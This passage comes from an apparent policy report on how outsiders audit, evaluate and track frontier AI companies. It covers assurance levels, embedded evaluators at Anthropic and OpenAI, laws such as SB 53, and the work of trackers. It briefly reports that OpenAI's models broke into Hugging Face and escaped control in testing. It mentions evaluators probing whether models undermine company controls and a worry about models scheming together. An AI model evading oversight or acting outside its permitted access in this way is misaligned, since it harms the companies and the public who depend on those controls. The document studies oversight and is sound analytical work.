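| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Also samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, and staff in several departments | The company followed its procedure for the version it named. Auditors find the February use if it is in their sample or somebody mentions it. |
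| AAL-3, high | Years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Nobody made substantial use of the model before the tests, unless someone compromised the monitoring. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | The claim is false, even if the company tried hard to hide the February use. |

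The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for checking promises. At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, so they add little evidence about when the company did something. At AAL-2, they can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. AAL-3 and AAL-4 add protection against deliberate deception. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

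No level of assurance can make a vague claim precise. "Tested" could mean three weeks of attacks by specialists or one afternoon with a benchmark, and "internal use" could begin when the first engineer uses the model or when the whole staff does. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use, which is compatible with the claim if its own staff had tested the model earlier. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. Until there is one, auditors will often have to measure a company against its own policy, however vague.

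### Who pays the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the company to choose and pay its auditor, but this has gone badly in other industries. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the risk of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

The paper calls for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company. Other safeguards could start sooner:

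- Lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone on the team discloses their financial ties.
- People wait for a set period before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits, in either direction.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- A separate body inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one the United States set up for accountants after Enron.

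Auditors should also avoid depending on a single client. Other fields limit each client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so a specialist auditor could exceed that limit with almost any of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, which would make it less protective.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

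A modest version of this already exists. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, using internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR later examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers the dangers of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

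These reviews go well beyond what a tracker can do, but they start from a report that the company wrote. A reviewer can test the report's argument and ask about gaps, but may not learn of an incident that the company doesn't disclose.

Outside tests of models have had a similar weakness, because evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in came from a much earlier stage of development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors a model and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn from the model alone. The argument is sound, though the paper is slightly promotional, since Apollo Research wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself.

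### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The terms that followed are quite different at the two companies.

| Question | Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
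| Who is inside? | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (six people for four months), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What do they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment |
| What is closed to them? | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope |
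| Can they publish? | Yes, METR doesn't need approval | Yes, Apollo Research plans two reports |
| What can the company remove? | Passages in narrow categories | Under Apollo Research's terms, confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Can evaluators object in public? | Yes, without revealing the passage | Yes, Apollo Research can explain how a removal affects its conclusions |

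Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The company withholds the model architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors, but aims to share details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

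Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators much less access than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The consultancy Accenture is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in early talks. The evaluator's tier therefore matters when judging a claim that outsiders "reviewed" something at Anthropic.

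OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of the four organisations a separate task:

- Apollo Research investigates whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess the company's monitoring again.
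- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This unusual rule is in Apollo Research's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In the invented case above, suppose an engineer mentions that her team had the model in February. If OpenAI declined to attest to this and Apollo Research found no log to confirm it, Apollo Research could not publish her remark. It could still state that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how that limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded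 Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge, because the evaluators don't have employee-level access. He is right on the terms published so far. Scoped access may be enough to answer the questions both sides agreed on, but an employee can also ask about something odd they notice in another team's work. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge later.

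Neither arrangement is fully independent, since the companies choose who comes in. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't pick its examiners. Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

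Goodfire is the weakest of the four as a check on OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but he thinks its task looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer without revealing much to the public about OpenAI's conduct.

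Measured against the four assurance levels, METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. The access is broad, but AAL-3 would require the authority to examine anything, including the architecture. (This is an independent comparison, and Anthropic hasn't claimed a level.)

### The White House accord

OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support a promise it made to the US government. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the accord covers internal controls and a committee of the board.

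The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The evaluators don't fill that role, because METR's job at Anthropic is to assess Anthropic's risks and practices, not whether the six companies have kept the accord.

The accord also seems to require less than the chief executives had promised earlier that month. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's four agreements satisfy the accord, even though they fall short of Altman's pledge. A tracker could begin by checking whether each of the six signatories has named an outside evaluator and published the terms.

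### What the laws require

Laws can turn a voluntary policy into a duty without dictating everything in it. The table covers the main rules for large developers of frontier models.

| Law | Must a company publish a policy? | Must it follow the policy? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | The attorney general can sue, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
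| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories of the code give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary | Yes, for signatories; others must show that they comply with the Act in another way | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

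California's SB 53 addresses several of the gaps trackers look for. A large developer has to publish a policy and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the company chooses its own thresholds, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

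The law also requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials might therefore receive some evidence about the invented claim on testing before internal use, but it would be the company's own summary, and the public would not normally see it.

Under the European system, the AI Office can request documents and evaluate a model itself, while the public, including trackers, may get only a summary of a company's safety policy. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with a binding law.

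The laws also cover different dangers. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour by models, but don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the European code partly covers. A company could comply with both state laws and still face lawsuits like those at least eight states have filed against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users.

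### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. (The unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part.)

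Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If he proves the second allegation, the case will document the violation with evidence no tracker could have obtained. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

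These are allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The company also said it had been open about the incidents and had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

According to the California Attorney General, the investigation has already led OpenAI to tell his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he also complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Legal powers can evidently get more out of a company than a tracker's email can, but the process is slow and the company may resist.

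### What is left for trackers

Trackers are still useful when a regulator has legal powers. An attorney general can demand documents and seek penalties, but has many other industries to watch and needs a reason to open an investigation. Trackers can supply one, as The Midas Project tried to do when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Someone also has to judge whether a company's policy is good, since SB 53 may not stop the company from setting an absurdly high threshold. Trackers can point out such thresholds, and they can more easily notice when a company raises one because companies must publish changes and explain them. The laws therefore give trackers better information and more reason to read it closely, especially in California.

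Enforcing commitments by law may make companies' policies vaguer, since lawyers have a reason to cut any promise that could lead to a fine. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that legal risk caused the change.

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows more clearly how vague wording benefits a company, since a precise rule would have made it harder for OpenAI to defend itself. But OpenAI's promise to clarify the rule suggests that limiting its liability wasn't its only aim.

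A vague policy protects a company less against a suit like Bonta's, which also targets reassuring public statements. The company would have to tone those down too, and customers and investors might notice. Lawmakers can also limit vagueness by specifying what a policy must contain. The European code requires signatories to define risk levels by measurable capabilities, so a signatory that replaced its thresholds with general language would depart from the code.

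## What trackers achieve and why they are hard to sustain

Trackers can't demand documents or fine anyone, so they depend on companies caring enough about the findings to change something. Some evidence suggests that companies do, but most of it is about what they disclose rather than how they behave. Each new edition also takes a lot of work, and some of the smallest trackers have stopped.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

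The most direct evidence is about a related group, the outsiders who test models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues for Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies.

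For the 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk, they then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the companies, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none in 154 cases (86%). They also looked for effects on public policy and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one case involved binding action.

A finding was counted as having "no response" unless the company had publicly documented a response and explicitly credited the finding. If a university team reported a jailbreak and the company quietly blocked it in the next release, the finding would still be among the 154, even though the team had made the model safer. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies ignored a serious finding, and the true share could be much lower. Companies may also have had too little time to respond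 to findings from the summer of 2026.

The result applies only partly to trackers. Evaluators typically report flaws in a model, which can take weeks of engineering to fix, whereas trackers often report that a document is missing, which a company can fix by publishing one. Trackers should therefore find it easier to get a response, but harder to get one that changes how a company builds or releases its models.

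### Changes that followed a complaint

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is an example of a company doing what a tracker had asked. OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to maintain a public scorecard showing its models' risk level in each category. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model was no higher than Medium in any category. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch complained about this repeatedly. OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" section near the bottom of its page on the model, but it gave only an overall level. Five days after Stein-Perlman posted more criticism, OpenAI published a system card with test results and almost all of the promised scorecard.

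The timing is consistent with him having caused this, but others were also pressing OpenAI. US senators had asked about its safety promises, and the Washington Post had reported that the company had rushed the model's tests. OpenAI may also have already planned to publish the system card. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without a statement from the company or its internal records.

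xAI's safety policy is a less happy case. Even if The Midas Project's complaint about the missed deadline helped to bring out the final version, that version no longer had the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A tracker that only counted published policies would have recorded an improvement.

Being publicly listed was evidently not enough to make other companies act. Six of the Seoul signatories that METR listed as having no safety policy still had none ten months later.

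Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that companies had improved over time and gave Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. The institute may well have contributed to this openness, since whistleblowing is one of the main subjects of its survey. But disclosing the policy doesn't show that Google now treats employees who raise concerns better.

Meta's score in the AI Safety Index may also have risen partly because the company answered the survey. Fortune reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not answered it for the December 2025 edition. Meta answered the next survey and was the only returning company whose score rose. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its score dropped sharply. The experts may have seen changes in conduct at both companies, but they also had more information about Meta and less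 about xAI.

Grades don't reliably improve disclosure either. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, had an average score of 37 out of 100 and a top score of 54, according to Fortune (2023). The average later rose to 58, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, as Exame reported. The fall counts against the idea that grading makes companies steadily disclose more, though it doesn't prove that they became more secretive, because the average can also change when an index adds companies or changes its questions.

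Some disclosure gaps have also lasted. In 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers behind the index, said that companies disclosed even less about data and computing power than his team had expected. Two years later, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* still listed how xAI acquires its training data as "Not disclosed".

A tracker could test its own effect with an experiment instead of guessing from the order of events. Suppose it finds 100 gaps that companies could close by publishing something. It picks 50 at random, writes to the companies about those, and doesn't mention the rest until the next edition. If companies close 20 of the gaps it wrote about and only five of the others, the letters probably worked. (This design and its numbers are invented.) The tracker would have to hold back 50 valid complaints for several months, and it would learn only about its effect on disclosure.

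### The end of AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said the project was unfunded and that he ran it alone. One reader suggested adding a simpler version that people could share widely, similar to what an Australian animal-protection group produces before elections. He replied that this would be "effortful and costly and imperfect", and that he expected someone else to make one soon.

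Stein-Perlman started quickly, with seven forum posts listed from the first month or so. One covered the Seoul commitments on the day the British government announced them. Others covered Google DeepMind's new safety policy and companies' failure to use outside evaluators.

Stein-Perlman alone set the pace of his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. He published nothing in it between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025, a period that included the deadline for the Seoul commitments. He still wrote a forum post about Meta's new safety policy in February, so he hadn't lost interest, but he had no colleague who could keep the newsletter going.

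In May 2025 Stein-Perlman came back with a scorecard he had redone from scratch, on a new site that the team at Lightcone had designed for him. When readers criticised the percentages, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He also opened a second site, on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, but stopped updating both sites less than four months later.

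Stein-Perlman's last post for the project, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, is about how companies lobby on AI laws. In it, he doesn't say goodbye or explain why he stopped. His forum profile now describes him as "researching donation opportunities" and lists AI Lab Watch as earlier work, and his LessWrong profile mentions research on priorities for philanthropy. His next two forum posts, in October and December 2025, were about political donations and the tax treatment of donations.

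Two things he wrote may help explain why he moved on. In that last post, he said he thought SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were too weak to make much difference, although experts he trusted were more optimistic. Someone with that view could easily decide that directing donations does more good than rescoring companies. He also had little sign that most companies were listening. After he criticised xAI's safety policy, he noted in the newsletter that xAI hadn't replied. But he gave neither as his reason, and he may simply have had a better offer or grown tired of the work.

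Interest among his readers may have faded as well. His launch post on the forum scored 128, and a May 2024 post on Anthropic's governance scored 134. His three 2025 posts about AI companies scored between 23 and 51. Forum votes are a poor measure of influence, since they depend on the topic and on who happens to be reading, and they don't measure press coverage.

A tracker can also appear active long after it has ended. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in a newsletter directory, still listed the newsletter as weekly and "Active" nine months after its last issue. The newsletter had published only 20 issues in about 16 months. A reader who relied on the directory could easily mistake year-old scores for current ones.

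### 333 entries, twice a year

The workload helps explain why one person struggles to keep a tracker going. The AI Safety Index rates nine companies on 37 indicators, so each edition needs 333 entries. The table shows how many weeks of full-time work this and two other rubrics would take, assuming a 40-hour week and either one or three hours per entry. The hours per entry are guesses, meant only to show the scale.

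| Rubric | Companies × indicators | Entries | At one hour each | At three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, one edition | 9 × 37 | 333 | 8 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 × 30 | 480 | 12 weeks | 36 weeks |
| SaferAI | 12 × 65 | 780 | 20 weeks | 59 weeks |

At three hours per entry, finding and writing up the evidence for two editions of the index a year would take one person 50 weeks. Grading would take more time, and a second scorer, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would add further work.

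Some entries, such as whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, take a minute to check, while others require a small research project. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), the evidence on Google DeepMind alone covers the EU AI Act, a failed California bill called SB 1047, the RAISE Act, and federal plans to override state AI laws. Staff saved time by carrying over findings from the previous edition as a recap, but positions change, so someone has to recheck them. Anthropic, for instance, moved from "Support If Amended" to neutral on SB 1047, as Stein-Perlman recorded in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*.

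Staff chose the companies for the Summer 2026 edition using an April ranking, and the cut-off for evidence was in June. To collect all the evidence between those dates, they would have had to finish about nine entries per working day. They presumably began earlier on the eight companies they already covered.

Even at this pace, the grades were out of date within three months of the cut-off. By then, xAI had replaced its safety policy, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's latest grade as of early December, a C, is therefore based only on evidence from before its most serious incident of the year.

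### Silent companies and pages that change

A company can save a tracker a lot of work by answering questions. When Stein-Perlman sent questions to the companies early in his project, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied with corrections and two pieces of information that had not been public. *Questions for labs* records that no other company had sent substantive corrections by then, and even Anthropic left most of his questions unanswered. The Future of Life Institute gets a better response to its survey, but four of the nine companies still didn't answer in 2026.

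The replies make the record more accurate, but they can also bias it, because a company has much more reason to correct a score that is too low than one that is too high. If only Anthropic sends corrections, its scores may gradually rise relative to other companies' scores, even though every correction is true. A tracker can limit this by recording which scores changed after a company wrote in.

Web pages create more work because a company can edit them at any time. For example, OpenAI added a risk section to its GPT-4o page, and a tracker who had saved the page earlier and never returned would have missed it. Trackers' own pages move too, and METR's list of safety policies now exists in an older and a newer version.

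If each of the 333 entries cites three pages, a single edition relies on about 1,000 pages. Someone has to save a dated copy of each one, or the evidence for a grade may disappear before anyone can dispute it.

### OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man brought legal documents from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston's home. Johnston was the founder and sole employee of The Midas Project, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). The group produced the Seoul Commitment Tracker and The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had moved away from its non-profit origins.

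The documents were a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. According to Johnston, OpenAI asked for the names of every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to, and for what the group had told the former employees. Futurism also cites an NBC News count of at least seven non-profits in a similar position.

OpenAI says it needed the information for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to restructure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors had ties to its critics. He was responding to complaints from Encode, which had also received a subpoena. He said OpenAI wasn't suing Encode and that having a sheriff deliver the papers was standard procedure.

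Kwon also described The Midas Project as one of several groups, some of them "suddenly newly formed", that had campaigned for Musk's position. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. He wrote, in an exchange quoted in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, that he would have told OpenAI this if it had asked. He had also said that Musk's own company made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

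OpenAI could reasonably ask whether its opponent in a lawsuit was paying for a public campaign against it. But demanding every conversation with a former employee goes much further than asking about funding. Former employees are among the few people who can tell a tracker what a company does in private, and some will be less willing to talk if the company could later obtain their names.

Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. He had no staff to handle such problems, which a large organisation can give to its lawyers.

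He kept going anyway, and in 2026 he challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack. The subpoena doesn't explain why the Seoul Commitment Tracker initially stopped being updated, since the tracker's last known update came six months before the subpoena.

### Who pays for outside scrutiny

Only a few funders support this kind of work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to their funders. Companies did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly across companies, and some receive money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The paper covers only the funding links that evaluators and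 funders disclose, so there may be more.

The study covers evaluators, but trackers face much the same choice. A tracker funded by donations stays independent of the companies but can lose its budget when a single donor changes priorities. One that sells services to the companies has a steadier income but also a conflict of interest. For example, SaferAI ranked G42 third and also helped write G42's policy. Such a conflict can make even a sound score look suspect.

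METR keeps a list of companies' safety policies, and its staff also assess risks inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The list contains no grades, so METR has few opportunities to favour any company. If METR started grading the policies, readers would have good reason to ask whether it could give Anthropic a failing grade without losing access to the company.

This conflict of interest is hard to avoid completely, because people who know enough to judge a company tend to be those with access to it. Those best able to judge its tests often design such tests for a living. Disclosure is the minimum, and a better rule would bar anyone who has advised a company in the past two years from scoring it. However, a tracker with three or four staff might then have nobody left to score some companies.

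### What could keep trackers going

#### A permanent host

A university or established institute that runs a tracker can replace someone who leaves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in 2023 and was still running in 2025, and the AI Safety Index has had four editions. Both have organisations behind them. AI Lab Watch had only one maintainer and ended when he moved on.

The larger projects also had more money, so this doesn't prove that hosting works. A host can also lose interest. Some easy habits would help any tracker, with or without a host, such as dating every entry, letting others download the data, and putting a clear notice on the front page when updates stop. Another team could then continue the work without starting again.

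#### Pooled evidence

Trackers now repeat a lot of each other's searches. In the autumn of 2025, Stein-Perlman and the Future of Life Institute both maintained summaries of how companies had lobbied on the EU AI Act, SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the federal override of state laws. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, while Stein-Perlman specified that Google's registered position was "Oppose Unless Amended" and that Meta had registered only "Concerns".

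A shared archive of documents, dates and exact quotations would let each tracker spend more time on judgement. But an error in the archive would spread to every tracker that used it, so trackers should share the original documents and keep their interpretations separate. For example, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI opposed SB 53, while Kwon, according to The Decoder, said that the company had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. An archive entry that just said "opposed" would present Stein-Perlman's interpretation as fact, whereas OpenAI's letter would let readers decide who is right.

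#### Language models as searchers

A language model can read a thousand pages much faster than a person. If a model found the relevant passage for each of the 333 entries and a person spent 15 minutes checking each one, the work would take that person about 83 hours, or two full-time weeks, compared with eight weeks at an hour per entry.

If the model misses a document, a company can get a zero for something it did publish, and the person checking has no passage to look at. The model may also quote an outdated version of a policy, an easy mistake with Anthropic, which has published nine versions. It is still sensible to use such a tool only to supplement a search by hand, as Wang and colleagues did.

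Their 480 published scores would make a good test for a current model. Someone could give the model the same criteria and cut-off date, then compare its scores with theirs. A perfect match is unrealistic, since the two human scorers often disagreed at first.

There is also a conflict of interest, because the best models come from the companies under scrutiny. After the Hugging Face attack, a comment on Stein-Perlman's LessWrong profile page raised a similar objection, that the outside investigators had to analyse transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The commenter thought this might be acceptable for now, but not if models were scheming together. Searching public documents carries less risk than analysing those transcripts, and a tracker can reduce the risk further by running models from two rival companies and checking where they disagree.

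#### Reports and replies required by law

Laws like SB 53 already make part of the trackers' work easier. Tegmark wants to go much further, and told Fortune he would like "something like an FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that regulates food and drugs. Such an agency would take over some of the trackers' work, but setting it up would take years.

A duty to reply would be a smaller step. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and Casper and his colleagues conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Under one simple version, a company that received a serious finding from a recognised evaluator would have 60 days to publish a reply. It would have to say whether it accepted the finding, what it had changed, and when someone would check the fix.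 (The 60 days and the list of contents are an illustration, not the study's proposal.)

Companies could still give empty replies, and someone would have to decide which evaluators count as recognised, or companies would receive too many trivial complaints. But failing to reply would itself be a breach. Companies would also have to name the finding that led to a fix, so outsiders could tell a quiet repair like the one in the jailbreak example from inaction.
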